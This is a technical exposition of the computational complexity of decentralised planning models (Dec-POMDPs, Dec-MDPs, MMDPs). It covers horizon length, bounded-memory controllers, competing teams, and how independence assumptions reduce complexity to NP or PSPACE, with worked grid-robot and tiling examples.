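An algorithm can still guarantee a bound on its error if it doesn't also guarantee to finish quickly. *Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (Amato, Carlin and Zilberstein, 2007) presents an algorithm that builds policy trees for two agents from the last step backwards. It discards a tree if, for every belief about the system and the partner's tree, some remaining tree is at most ε worse. A linear program checks this by searching for the belief at which the tree has its greatest advantage. If the algorithm prunes this way once per agent at each of T steps, the team loses at most 2Tε. Setting ε just under 0.05 therefore keeps the loss below 1 over ten steps.

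A smaller ε removes fewer trees, and at ε = 0 the method is an exact algorithm with all its memory problems. In some of their experiments, Amato and colleagues raised ε whenever the program exceeded ten minutes per step or two gigabytes of memory, so the limits of the computer determined how good a guarantee they got. Koops (2025) presents new algorithms for both exact and approximate planning.

### Shorter, longer and endless horizons

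The horizon determines how many histories a policy has to cover, and the complexity of the exact threshold problem changes with it:

| Horizon | Histories per agent | Complexity for a fixed number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| a constant T ≥ 2 | polynomially many | NP-complete |
| T < \|S\| | exponentially many | NEXP-complete |
| any finite T, in binary | up to doubly exponentially many | NEXP-hard; in nondeterministic doubly exponential time |
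| infinite | infinitely many | undecidable |

For any constant horizon T, the number of histories an agent can have is polynomial in |Ωᵢ|. With T = 3 and ten possible observations, for example, there are 1 + 10 + 100 = 111. A joint policy is therefore a short certificate that can be evaluated in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. It is already NP-hard at T = 2, because two steps are enough to encode the one-step team problem of 1982. The agents receive their observations in the first step and choose their actions in the second.

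The proof of membership in NEXP uses the condition T < |S|, but any other polynomial limit on T would also work. If the horizon is written in binary without a limit, a short input can specify a million steps, and an agent with two observations then needs a policy with 2^1,000,000 − 1 entries. A nondeterministic machine would need doubly exponential time just to write down such policies. The lower bound is still NEXP, so the theorems of 2000 and 2002 leave an exponential gap in running time between the two bounds. Ordinary MDPs go from P-complete to EXP-complete under the same change, so a jump in complexity is plausible for teams too.

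Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that the infinite-horizon threshold problem is undecidable even for a single-agent POMDP, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every instance. Their proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which read a string of symbols and move at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the symbol. No algorithm can decide in general whether some string makes such a machine accept with a probability above a given threshold. An agent that observes nothing faces the same problem if we treat the symbols as its actions.

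A POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent, so this result also applies to Dec-POMDPs. *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Allen, 2015) makes the same point for the wider class of stochastic games. The result applies to Dec-MDPs too, because adding an agent that sees the full state and has only one action, as in the 2000 proof, turns any POMDP into a Dec-MDP with the same optimal value.

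The infinite-horizon problem is undecidable for both average reward per step and total reward, with or without discounting. Approximation does help with discounting, which multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ for some γ below 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the rewards after the first T steps add at most γᵀ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this bound is below 0.1 at T = 44, so an optimal policy for 44 steps, continued in any way, has a value within 0.1 of the infinite-horizon optimum. Computing this policy is possible in principle, but with two observations each agent's policy tree has about 18 trillion nodes.

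With discounting, cutting off the horizon can approximate the best value, but it can't always determine whether that value exceeds a threshold. If the two are exactly equal, no finite horizon is long enough to show it. Without discounting, a reward in the distant future counts as much as an immediate one, so the horizon can't be cut off in this way. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that even approximation is undecidable for undiscounted problems.

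### Limiting what the agents remember

Policies are long because they depend on whole histories, and limiting memory is one way to shorten them. A finite-state controller has a fixed number q of memory states. For each combination of memory state and latest observation, a table gives the agent's action and its next memory state. With q = 1, the policy is memoryless and depends only on the latest observation. An agent with four memory states and two possible observations needs a table with eight rows, however long the process runs, whereas a full policy tree for the same agent over 20 steps has 1,048,575 nodes.

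Such tables can serve as certificates for the threshold problem. Once each agent's controller is fixed, the system state, memory states and latest observations together form a Markov chain. With two such agents and 16 system states, the chain has at most 16 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 1,024 states. A computer can update the chain's probabilities step by step and add up the expected rewards in polynomial time. The threshold problem for controllers is therefore in NP when the number of agents is fixed, the horizon is short and q has a polynomial limit.

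Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved that the decentralised problem with memoryless policies is NP-complete for any fixed number of agents from two upwards. Finding a good memoryless policy for a single-agent POMDP is already NP-complete, so adding agents does not change the complexity class, whereas with full histories it raises the class from PSPACE to NEXP. The problem remains NP-complete if the memory limit q is part of the input, because this includes the case q = 1.

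Combining bounded memory with approximation doesn't generally make the problem solvable in polynomial time. *Nonapproximability Results* proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best memoryless policy for a POMDP unless P = NP. The same holds for policies that depend on the time as well as the latest observation.

A team with limited memory can also lose most of its reward. Suppose an agent sees one of 100 equally likely symbols, then a blank, and earns a reward of 1 if it then names the symbol. With full memory it always succeeds, but with four memory states it can distinguish only four cases after the blank, so its expected reward is at most 0.04.

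We could solve this example by allowing 100 memory states, but no polynomial limit is enough for every problem. For any such limit, Goldsmith and Mundhenk's quiz has boards on which an optimal joint policy earns 1 but every pair of controllers within the limit has a negative value. Otherwise, whenever a consistent tiling existed, some pair of controllers within the limit would have a positive expected reward and serve as a short certificate for TILING. NEXP would then equal NP, which is known to be false. Bounded memory is safe only if the structure of a problem guarantees that some short policy is optimal.

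### Rival teams

Goldsmith and Mundhenk also studied two teams of equal size with opposing interests. They asked whether the first team has a joint policy that gives each of its members a positive expected reward whatever the second team does. For teams of two or more, this problem is complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems solvable in nondeterministic exponential time with an oracle that immediately answers NP questions. These questions may be exponentially long.

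To prove membership, the machine guesses the first team's policies and builds them into the process. It also stores the full history in each state, which makes the process exponentially larger but lets the rivals use memoryless policies without losing anything. Deciding whether some such policy can stop the first team is an NP problem, so one call to the oracle answers it.

The hardness proof uses two boards. The first team must tile one, and the rivals try to tile the other, starting with the first team's final row. If the rivals can do this, they keep the first team's expected reward at 0. Otherwise it is positive. The first team can therefore get a positive expected reward exactly when some tiling of its board ends in a row that cannot start any tiling of the second board.

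This proof needs two members on each team because a lone player could cheat, as the single controller could on the impossible board. Goldsmith and Mundhenk left the complexity for single-member teams open. Allen later analysed a different kind of competition, in which the first team needs a positive expected reward only when its rivals also expect one. This condition excludes opponents who would sacrifice their own reward to harm the first team. The resulting problem is NEXP^NP-complete for teams of any size.

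Competition makes planning harder only if P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a NEXP machine could compute the NP oracle's answers itself in exponential time, so NEXP^NP would equal NEXP.

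## What properties distinguish the classes of decentralised problem?

The two agents in the tiling quiz are closely linked through their observations and shared penalties. Many real teams have fewer links. NASA landed the rovers Spirit and Opportunity on opposite sides of Mars, where neither could block or observe the other, although their pictures of similar rocks might be partly redundant. In *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004) use rovers like these as an example of a team whose members interact only through the value of their results.

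In the same year, Goldman and Zilberstein classified decentralised problems mainly by whether agents can affect each other's part of the state, whether they can affect each other's observations, and how much of the state they observe. They also singled out teams that work towards a goal state. Becker and colleagues added a criterion for rewards and allowed for features of the environment that no agent controls.

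### Dividing up the state

To say that one agent doesn't affect another's part of the state, we first need to divide the state into parts. For two robots on a grid the division is S = S₁ × S₂, where Sᵢ contains the possible positions of robot i. Becker and colleagues use the more general form

S = S₀ × S₁ × … × Sₙ.

The component S₀ holds external features, such as the time or the weather, that may affect the agents but that the agents cannot affect. Each feature belongs to exactly one component. Agent i's local state is the pair ŝᵢ = (sᵢ, s₀), so a rover's local state might consist of its location, the data it has collected and the time left in the day.

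Dividing the state this way does not by itself restrict the problem. Allen (2009), in *Agent Interactions in Decentralized Environments*, proves that every Dec-POMDP has an equivalent factored version. The proof puts the whole original state into S₀ and gives each agent a dummy variable that always equals 1. In that version the agents' actions change S₀, which only the independence conditions forbid.

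### Transition independence

For two agents without external features, transitions are independent if

Pr(s₁′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂, s₂′) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁),

and the same holds with the agents' roles exchanged. The transition table is then a product, P = P₁ · P₂. In the plain meeting problem, two robots whose moves each succeed with probability 0.8 both succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The condition includes the partner's new state s₂′ because the random outcomes of the two robots' moves must also be independent. Suppose a gust of wind stops both robots with probability 0.2 and otherwise lets both move. Each robot succeeds with probability 0.8 whatever its partner does, but both succeed together with probability 0.8, rather than the 0.64 that independence would give. Transitions are therefore not independent under the two-part division.

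If we treat the gust as an external feature, they become independent again under Becker and colleagues' definition:

P(s′ | s, a) = P₀(s₀′ | s₀) · P₁(s₁′ | ŝ₁, a₁, s₀′) · … · Pₙ(sₙ′ | ŝₙ, aₙ, s₀′).

A movable obstacle violates the property, and external features cannot restore it. In Goldman and Zilberstein's example, two rovers push an obstacle from opposite sides, so where each ends up depends on whether the other is pushing. In the factored state, the obstacle's position cannot belong to S₁ or S₂, because both rovers can change it, or to S₀, because no agent may change an external feature.

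### Observation independence

Observations are independent if each agent's observation depends only on its own action and its own local states before and after it:

Pr(o₁ | s, a₁, a₂, s′, o₂) = O₁(o₁ | ŝ₁, a₁, ŝ₁′),

and likewise for the other agents. The plain meeting problem satisfies this condition, because each robot reads only its own coordinates.

Suppose the grid is dark and the robots carry flashlights, as in another of Goldman and Zilberstein's examples. A robot can read its coordinates if light falls on its cell, and otherwise it observes only darkness. Robot 1's observations therefore depend on where robot 2 is and whether robot 2's flashlight is on. The robots still move independently, so only their observations are coupled.

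Coupled observations can also carry messages. If one rover could leave a mark on a rock that another could see, the two could agree beforehand on what the marks mean. Becker and colleagues exclude such marks from the class they study.

### Reward independence

Becker and colleagues call rewards independent if there are local reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ and a function f such that

R(s, a, s′) = f(R₁(ŝ₁, a₁, ŝ₁′), …, Rₙ(ŝₙ, aₙ, ŝₙ′)),

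where raising any one local reward, with the others fixed, always raises the team's reward. The simplest choice for f is the sum. If each robot earns a point for reaching its own charging station and the team receives the total, rewards are independent.

Rewards are not independent if the robots on the four-cell strip earn a prize for ending up in the same cell. If robot 2 ends in cell 2, cell 2 is better for robot 1 than cell 3, but if robot 2 ends in cell 3, cell 3 is better. A local reward function for robot 1 would have to rank the two cells the same way in both cases, so no choice of R₁ and f works. The meeting problem still has independent transitions and observations.

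For the rovers, the coupling can lower or raise the total value of their work. Two experiments that give the same information are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, while two pictures that can be combined into a 3D model may be worth more.

### Full, joint and local observability

Goldman and Zilberstein distinguish three levels of observability by what a function of the observations can recover:

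| Property | Requirement | Example on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| full observability | each agent's observation determines the whole state: Fᵢ(oᵢ) = s′ | each robot sees both positions |
| joint full observability | the observations together determine the state: J(o₁, o₂) = s′ | each robot sees only its partner's position |
| local full observability | each agent's observation determines its own local state: Lᵢ(oᵢ) = ŝᵢ′ | each robot sees its own position |

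Full observability implies both local and joint full observability. Local full observability implies joint full observability, because the agents' local states together make up the whole state. The converse is false. For example, if each of two robots has a camera that shows only its partner's cell, together they know both positions, but neither observes its own.

Local full observability does not make observations independent. Allen and Zilberstein point out that agents may also observe the results of actions they took jointly. Observations also become dependent if each robot on the four-cell strip has a sensor that detects whether its partner is in a neighbouring cell. Each robot still reads its own position exactly, so the problem remains locally fully observable, but each robot's observation now depends on its partner's position as well.

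On the strip, this one extra bit raises the robots' chance of meeting from 0.6144 to 0.7168, because it lets them copy the policy of a controller that sees both positions. After a successful first move, robot 1 is in cell 2 and can use its sensor to tell whether its partner is in cell 3 or cell 4. Robot 2 can use its sensor in the same way from cell 3. The robots still don't have full observability, because robot 1 can't make this distinction from cell 1.

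### Why independence implies local observability

Goldman and Zilberstein prove that a Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations is locally fully observable. That is, if the agents' combined observations always identify the state, and no agent can influence another's movements or observations, then each agent's own observations identify its part of the state. Their proof uses a chain of conditional independence identities.

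Suppose robot 1's sensor reads "left half" in both cell 1 and cell 2, and robot 1 could be in either. Robot 2 is in cell 4 and receives some reading o₂. Since transitions are independent, robot 2's position doesn't rule out either cell for robot 1. Since observations are independent, robot 2 could receive o₂ in both cases. The pair ("left half", o₂) can therefore occur in both state (1, 4) and state (2, 4). The function J cannot map one pair to two states, so the problem is not a Dec-MDP. For it to be one, robot 1 would have to observe its own position, because robot 2 has no information that could resolve the ambiguity.

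Allen proves the lemma by a similar swap without assuming independent transitions, but that proof requires J to be correct for every entry in the observation table, even for positions that the robots can never occupy together. If J only has to be correct for states that can occur, the lemma needs independent transitions. Suppose a rigid rod always keeps robot 1 one cell to the left of robot 2, and only robot 2 has a sensor. Robot 2's reading reveals both positions, so the observations determine the state, but robot 1 never observes its own position. The observations are independent here, but the transitions are not.

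External features can also make the lemma fail. Suppose rain makes both robots' moves less reliable. Each robot reads its own position, but only robot 1 has a rain sensor. Transitions and observations are independent under Becker and colleagues' definitions, and the two observations together determine the state. However, robot 2's local state includes rain, which robot 2 does not observe. Robot 2 can only estimate whether it is raining from how often its moves have failed, so its earlier positions matter as well as its current one.

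Researchers avoid this problem in several ways. Seuken and Zilberstein specify that all agents observe the external features. Goldman and Zilberstein assume that every change in the system results from the agents' actions, except for predictable changes such as the passing of time. They left problems with shared but uncontrollable features open, because agents can use such features to coordinate without messages. For example, two robots that both see the weather could agree to meet at one place if the sun shines and at another if it rains.

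### When the problem splits into separate MDPs

If a Dec-MDP has independent transitions and observations, its agents observe their local states, and the team's reward is the sum of local rewards, the problem splits into one MDP for each agent. The value of a joint policy is then

V(δ) = E[total of R₁] + … + E[total of Rₙ].

The other agents cannot affect agent 1's local states, observations or rewards, so the first term depends only on δ₁. Likewise, each other term depends only on its own agent's policy. Each policy can therefore be optimised separately with the backward computation for ordinary MDPs, and the resulting policies together form an optimal joint policy. This still works when the agents share the same weather, provided they all observe it, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when the terms are correlated.

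Solving a separate MDP for each robot takes far less computation than solving a single MDP for the pair. On a 10 × 10 grid with five actions, each robot's MDP has 100 states, and one step of the backward computation takes about 100² × 5 = 50,000 operations, or 100,000 for both robots. A single MDP for the pair has 10,000 states and 25 joint actions, so one step takes about 10,000² × 25 = 2.5 billion operations.

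Reward independence as Becker and colleagues define it is not quite enough to split the problem into a separate one for each agent, although they state that the problem splits whenever all their conditions hold. Their definition covers one transition at a time, while an agent plans for its total reward over many steps. Suppose the team's reward at each step is the product of two positive local rewards. This meets the definition, because raising either factor raises the product. Agent 1 can earn local rewards of 5 and then 1, or 1 and then 4, so the first plan has the higher local total. But if agent 2 earns 1 and then 10, the first plan gives the team 5 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 15 and the second gives 1 × 1 + 4 × 10 = 41. Agent 1 therefore can't choose the better plan without knowing agent 2's policy. This problem does not arise when the team's reward is the sum of the local rewards, which Amato, Chowdhary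 and colleagues note is a common assumption in *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*.

Additive rewards alone are not enough to split a problem into independent ones either. Allen gives the example of city traffic, where the aim might be to maximise the sum of the drivers' inverse travel times. Each driver contributes a separate term to this sum, but their routes cannot be planned independently because the drivers delay one another.

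If the agents only partly observe their local states, a fully independent problem with additive rewards still splits into one problem per agent, but each is a POMDP instead of an MDP. If everything except the rewards is independent and the agents observe their local states, they still have to coordinate their policies, and the problem is NP-complete.

### When every agent sees everything

Full observability makes planning easy even if the agents' transitions and rewards are closely coupled. Boutilier introduced this case as the multi-agent Markov decision process, or MMDP. Because every agent knows the state, the backward computation for a single agent still works with joint actions (a₁, …, aₙ) in place of individual ones. During execution, each agent carries out its own part of the joint action for the current state. Free and immediate communication can also let every agent in a Dec-MDP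 know the state.

If several policies are optimal, the agents still need to agree on one, as the robots on the strip had to agree on their roles. A planner can ensure they do by giving every agent the same policy table.

Solving an MMDP is P-complete under the short-horizon convention, just like solving an ordinary MDP. The input for this result includes a full table of joint actions, and ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions. An algorithm that takes polynomial time in the size of the table may therefore still take exponential time in the number of agents.

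### How the surveys name the classes

Goldman and Zilberstein classify the problems by which independence properties hold and whether the team has a goal. Seuken and Zilberstein combine these definitions with those of Becker and colleagues, and also arrange the models in a grid by observability and communication. They also call full observability "individual observability". The survey by Amato and colleagues lists named models and includes most of the names below.

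| Properties | Name |
|---|---|
| no restrictions | Dec-POMDP |
| joint full observability | Dec-MDP |
| joint full observability, independent transitions and observations | TI Dec-MDP |
| the same, with additive rewards | separate MDPs |
| full observability | MMDP |
| independent transitions and observations, rewards summed over groups of neighbouring agents | ND-POMDP |

The networked distributed POMDP (ND-POMDP) suits sensor networks, in which each sensor's work affects the reward only in combination with its neighbours' work. It doesn't require joint full observability, so the lemma doesn't apply and a sensor may be uncertain about its own local state.

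"TI" stands for "transition independent", although the class also requires independent observations. The shorter name makes sense if the local states are themselves the observations. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) defines the state as the list of the agents' observations, s = (z¹, …, zⁿ). The probability of the next observations is then the probability of the next state, and a single formula expresses both kinds of independence:

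P(s′ | s, a) = p¹(z′¹ | z¹, a¹) · … · pⁿ(z′ⁿ | zⁿ, aⁿ).

Under the separate definitions, a Dec-MDP with independent transitions is not necessarily a TI Dec-MDP. The strip with neighbour sensors is a Dec-MDP with independent transitions, but it is not a TI Dec-MDP because each robot's observation depends on where its partner is.

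## Which independence assumptions bring the complexity down to NP?

In the plain meeting problem, neither robot can affect the other's movements or observations, and only the reward for meeting links their choices. Goldman and Zilberstein proved in 2004 that Dec-MDPs with independent transitions, independent observations and a joint reward are NP-complete. A table in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) still gives that bound.

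The theorem needs two further conditions that are easy to overlook. Each agent must observe its own local state, and no random feature such as the weather may affect several agents at once. The complexity changes if transitions and observations are independent but one of these conditions fails. For a fixed number of agents and a short horizon, it is:

| What an agent observes of its local state | Shared random features | Complexity |
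|---|---|---|
| all of it | none | NP-complete |
| all of it | visible to every agent | PSPACE-complete |
| part of it | none | PSPACE-complete |
| part of it | partly hidden | NEXP-complete |

The first row is Goldman and Zilberstein's theorem. The other rows follow from short arguments that are not in their paper or in the one Becker and colleagues published the same year.

### Why the current local state is enough

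In the meeting problem, a robot's past movements give it no information about its partner, although it could base its next move on every cell it has visited. After two steps on the four-cell strip, robot 1 may be in cell 2 because its first move succeeded and it then waited, or because its first move failed and its second succeeded. Robot 2's position has the same distribution in both cases.

To prove this in general for two agents, fix a joint policy and let h₁ and h₂ be the agents' histories of local states up to some time. Each step multiplies the probability of this pair of histories by P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) · P₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂), where a₁ depends only on h₁ and a₂ only on h₂. The probability is therefore a product,

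Pr(h₁, h₂) = F₁(h₁) · F₂(h₂),

and it follows that Pr(h₂ | h₁) = Pr(h₂).

Now keep agent 2's policy δ₂ fixed and look for agent 1's best response. Let r(s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) be the team's expected reward for one step, averaged over the possible next states. If agent 1 takes action a₁ in local state s₁ at time t, the team's expected reward for that step is

rₜ(s₁, a₁) = Σ Pr(h₂) · r(s₁, s₂, a₁, δ₂(h₂)),

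where the sum covers agent 2's possible histories at time t and s₂ is the last state in h₂. This reward depends only on s₁, a₁ and t, so agent 1 faces an ordinary MDP whose rewards change over time. The backward computation solves it and produces a table with one action for each local state and time.

It follows that some optimal joint policy consists entirely of such tables. Starting from any optimal joint policy, however much memory it uses, we can replace agent 1's policy with a table that is a best response to agent 2's policy, then replace agent 2's policy with a table that is a best response to agent 1's table. Neither replacement can lower the value. The current local state and the time are therefore a sufficient statistic. The time matters because a robot with ten steps left can head for a meeting point that it could not reach in two.

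The first replacement must work even when the partner uses memory. Goldman and Zilberstein's proof assumes that the partner's actions depend only on the current state. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) removes this restriction by backward induction from the last step, but omits the proof that Pr(h₂ | h₁) = Pr(h₂) for lack of space. That equality follows from the product formula above.

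The 2004 proof also contains a slip that is easy to fix. When Goldman and Zilberstein apply Bayes' rule, they set the probability of agent 1's new local state to 1 because agent 1 observes that state. The correct value is P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁), since the outcome of a move is uncertain beforehand. This cancels the same factor in the numerator, so agent 1's belief about agent 2 no longer depends on agent 1's own movements.

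The joint reward does not change this, because agents in this model do not observe the reward while the process runs. If robot 1 learned the team's reward after every step, it could infer something about robot 2's position and would have reason to remember earlier rewards.

### Checking a joint policy in polynomial time

On a 10 × 10 grid with a horizon of 30, each robot's table has 100 × 30 = 3,000 entries, whereas a policy based on whole histories could need more than a billion.

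Membership in NP requires a short certificate for every "yes" answer, and a joint policy made of tables can serve as one. Allen accordingly bases the upper bound on evaluating a given joint policy. Goldman and Zilberstein instead count that agent i has |Aᵢ|^(|Sᵢ|T) possible tables, note that evaluating one takes polynomial time, and conclude from this that the problem is in NP. Counting alone shows only that an exhaustive search takes exponential time.

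To check a certificate for two agents, let pᵢᵗ(s, a) be the probability that agent i is in local state s at time t and takes action a. A computer can calculate these probabilities forwards from the start state, separately for each agent. Because the agents' movements are independent, the value of the joint policy is

V(δ) = Σ p₁ᵗ(s₁, a₁) · p₂ᵗ(s₂, a₂) · r(s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂),

summed over all times, local states and actions. The computer then compares V(δ) with the threshold K. For the two robots on the 10 × 10 grid, the sum has at most 30 × 100 × 100 = 300,000 nonzero terms.

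The value of the optimal policy on the four-cell strip is simple to check. Robot 1 heads for cell 2 and stays there, so it ends in cell 2 with probability 0.96, missing it only if both of its moves fail. Robot 2 needs two successful moves, so it ends there with probability 0.64. The value is 0.96 × 0.64 = 0.6144, as before, and the calculation doesn't involve pairs of histories.

A full reward table grows exponentially with the number of agents, and so does this sum. Allen uses a more compact input, a joint reward structure, which lists extra rewards or penalties the team receives when specified events occur for two or more agents. The probability that all the events in an entry occur is the product of their separate probabilities, so the check takes polynomial time even when the number of agents varies.

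For general Dec-MDPs, Becker and colleagues assume that the horizon is similar in size to the number of global states, but remark that this class does not need that assumption. The remark is correct if time is part of each local state, as in their rover examples, because the input then lists every time step. If the input gives the horizon only as a binary number, the class includes ordinary MDPs with binary horizons, which are EXP-complete.

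### One decision each is already hard

The lower bound comes from the one-step team problem of the 1980s, which Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis call DTEAM. Agent i observes a number kᵢ between 1 and N and chooses one of M decisions uᵢ. All pairs of numbers are equally likely, and the cost is c(k₁, k₂, u₁, u₂). The problem is to decide whether some pair of decision rules keeps the total cost over all N² pairs of numbers at or below K.

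DTEAM is hard because it can encode graph colouring. Let each number an agent receives stand for a vertex of a graph, and each decision for one of three colours. The team incurs a penalty of 1 if the agents receive the same vertex and choose different colours, or if they receive adjacent vertices and choose the same colour. A total penalty of 0 is possible exactly when the graph can be coloured with three colours so that all neighbours differ, and deciding whether it can is NP-complete. The construction is the same as in the tiling quiz, except that the input lists every vertex, so a colouring is a short certificate.

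Becker and colleagues turn DTEAM into an independent Dec-MDP with a horizon of two. Each agent has a start state, N intermediate states and a final state:

1. In the start state, an agent has only one action, which takes it to one of the N intermediate states with equal probability. The agent observes which one it has reached.
2. In the intermediate state, it chooses one of M actions and moves to the final state. The team receives −c(k₁, k₂, u₁, u₂).

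Neither agent affects the other's movements or observations, and each always knows its own local state. The value of a joint policy is the negative of its total DTEAM cost divided by N², so the threshold for the Dec-MDP is −K/N².

In a graph with four vertices where every pair but one is adjacent, the two non-adjacent vertices can share a colour, so three colours are enough and the best value is 0. If we add the missing edge, three colours are no longer enough. Each agent has 3⁴ = 81 possible tables, which gives 6,561 joint policies. The best ones use the same colouring for both agents, with one pair of neighbours sharing a colour. They fail only when each agent receives a different vertex from that pair, which happens in 2 of the 16 cases, so the best value is −2/16 = −1/8.

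The equal probabilities in DTEAM let the two agents draw their numbers independently, but they are not essential to the hardness. If some pairs of numbers were more likely than others, we could keep the independent draws and multiply each cost by N² times the probability of its pair, without changing the expected cost of any joint policy.

This lower bound is weaker than the one for general Dec-MDPs. The general problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for the independent class this is true only if P ≠ NP.

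### A coin that both agents see

Shared random features can make an agent's current local state insufficient for choosing the best action. Suppose both agents see a coin flip at the first step. Agent 2's local state takes the coin's value, "heads" or "tails", and keeps it. At the second step a blank replaces the coin, and agent 1 gets a reward of 1 for naming agent 2's state. Agent 1 has to remember the coin to be sure of naming it correctly.

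If agent 1 remembers the coin, it is always right and the team's expected reward is 1. If it instead chooses actions from a table based only on its current local state and the time, the expected reward is at most 1/2, because it sees the same blank after heads and after tails.

Goldman and Zilberstein's assumption that all unpredictable changes result from the agents' actions excludes this example. Becker and colleagues do not exclude it, because the problem satisfies their definitions of transition independence, observation independence and local full observability when the coin is an external feature in S₀. Yet they cite Goldman and Zilberstein's lemma for the claim that the local state is sufficient.

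Their formula for the joint reward has the same limitation. It multiplies the probabilities of the agents' events, which is correct only if those events are independent. Suppose each agent presses a button when the visible coin shows heads, and the team earns a bonus if both press. Each agent presses with probability 1/2, so the formula gives the bonus a probability of 1/4, but the agents always press together, so the true probability is 1/2. Both the lemma and the formula are correct if the shared features change deterministically, like the time of day.

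Adding a permanent record of the toss to S₀ would solve the memory problem for a single coin. With a new coin at each step, the record would need 2ᵀ possible values. A general shortcut is unlikely, because visible random features make the class PSPACE-hard.

The argument uses a game in which a player and an opponent take turns setting true-or-false variables, and the player wants every clause of a logical formula to be true. Deciding whether the player can always win is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. In the team version, agent 1 takes the player's turns, and public coin tosses replace the opponent's. Agent 2 receives a random clause as its local state. Once, at the step that sets a variable, it may announce that this variable makes its clause true. A correct announcement earns a reward of 1.

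Agent 1's choices depend only on the public coins, so agent 2 can predict them and time its announcement. If the player has a winning strategy, the team can use it to get a reward of 1 every time. If not, every policy of agent 1 leaves some clause false after some sequence of tosses. Agent 2 receives that clause with positive probability, so the team's expected reward is below 1. Therefore, Becker and colleagues' theorem cannot hold for every problem that fits their definitions unless NP = PSPACE. It does hold if policies must be tables over current local states.

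### Agents that are unsure of their own state

Real robots often have imprecise position sensors. If each robot only partly observes its own position, the problem loses joint full observability and becomes a Dec-POMDP, even if transitions and observations are still independent. This class is PSPACE-hard because it contains every single-agent POMDP, which we can convert by adding a partner with one state, one action and one observation.

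Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether it is easier than NEXP. The formula for V(δ) above leads to an answer. It uses only the probabilities pᵢᵗ(s, a), so it doesn't require the agents to know their local states. A joint policy may need to specify an action for exponentially many histories, but its value depends on them only through this polynomial-size list of probabilities.

A guessing machine can compute the list without ever storing the whole policy. It explores agent 1's policy tree depth-first:

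1. At each node, it guesses an action a for the current history. For every local state s, it adds to p₁ᵗ(s, a) the probability that this history occurs and leaves agent 1 in s.
2. It follows the branch for each possible observation in turn, keeping only the nodes on the current path in memory.
3. After finishing the tree, it keeps the list for agent 1 and does the same for agent 2.
4. It calculates V(δ) from the two lists and compares it with K.

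With two possible observations and a horizon of 30, each tree has more than a billion nodes, but the machine stores at most 30 of them at once. It visits each node only once, so it can discard the action it guessed there. The probabilities also fit in polynomial memory, because each is a sum of products and each product has at most polynomially many input numbers as factors.

By Savitch's theorem, an ordinary machine with polynomial memory can solve any problem that a guessing machine with polynomial memory can. The independent Dec-POMDP is therefore PSPACE-complete, which makes it easier than the general problem unless PSPACE = NEXP. The same method shows that the problem with fully observed local states and visible coins is also in PSPACE. For that problem, the machine explores the tree of public coin sequences and guesses one action at each node for every local state of every agent.

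The depth-first method does not work for general Dec-POMDPs. If the agents' histories are correlated, the expected reward depends on which actions they take after particular pairs of histories. While exploring agent 2's tree, the machine would need the actions it guessed for agent 1 after every history that could occur alongside agent 2's current one, but it has already erased those guesses.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* treats partial observability and decentralisation as separate sources of complexity that compound, with decentralisation raising the complexity from PSPACE to NEXP. With full independence and no shared features, decentralisation no longer adds complexity, so planning for a team of agents that are unsure of their own states is in the same complexity class as planning for one such agent.

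Hidden shared features raise the complexity back to NEXP. In the tiling quiz of 2000, the agents have no influence on the addresses or on the automata that compare them. We can therefore put all of these in S₀, and the quiz then meets Becker and colleagues' definitions of independent transitions and observations. Neither agent observes all of S₀, so the quiz is a Dec-POMDP, and the original proof shows that Dec-POMDPs with these independence properties are NEXP-complete. Hidden shared features are common in practice. For example, when several sensors track a moving target, none of them controls the target, but all their readings depend on it.

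### Two conjectures about memory

Goldman and Zilberstein also made conjectures about how much an agent has to remember when one of their conditions fails. Their first conjecture is that an optimal policy for an independent Dec-POMDP depends on an agent's entire sequence of observations.

A belief about the agent's own local state turns out to be enough. Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin, in *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models*, show that in any Dec-POMDP an agent can act optimally on a probability distribution over system states and its partners' histories. For two independent agents this distribution factors as

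Pr(s₁, s₂, h₂ | h₁) = Pr(s₁ | h₁) · Pr(s₂, h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are now histories of observations. The second factor is the same for all of agent 1's histories of a given length. Agent 1 therefore needs only the time and its belief about s₁, just as if it were alone in a POMDP.

Many sequences can lead to the same belief, so there can be far fewer beliefs than sequences. If a rover runs ten equally reliable tests on a rock to determine which of two types it is, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of results. The belief depends only on how many tests were positive, so it takes at most 11 values. The conjecture therefore does not hold for every problem, but in some problems the number of reachable beliefs can still grow exponentially with the horizon.

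Under the second conjecture, the same holds for Dec-MDPs with independent transitions but dependent observations, and in this case a worst-case example confirms it. In the example, agent 2's local state displays a new random bit at each of n steps, and agent 1 reads it with a sensor. Agent 2's state also permanently stores one of these bits and its position in the sequence, but agent 1 can't see which one. Agent 1 then has to repeat all n bits in order, and the team loses a point if agent 1 gets the stored bit wrong.

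Agent 1 avoids every penalty only if it reproduces the whole sequence, so it must remember all n bits. Any two sequences require different actions later, and there are 1,048,576 possible sequences for n = 20. Agent 1's actions don't affect agent 2's state, and agent 2 observes that state completely, so the example is a Dec-MDP with independent transitions.

With three or more agents, dependent observations raise the complexity to NEXP. In the 2000 version of the tiling proof, a third agent with only one action observes the entire quiz. If we treat the quiz as that agent's local state, transitions are independent and each agent knows its own local state, but the other two agents' observations depend on the third agent's state. Allen and Zilberstein likewise describe the drop to NP as specific to problems in which both transitions and observations are fully independent.

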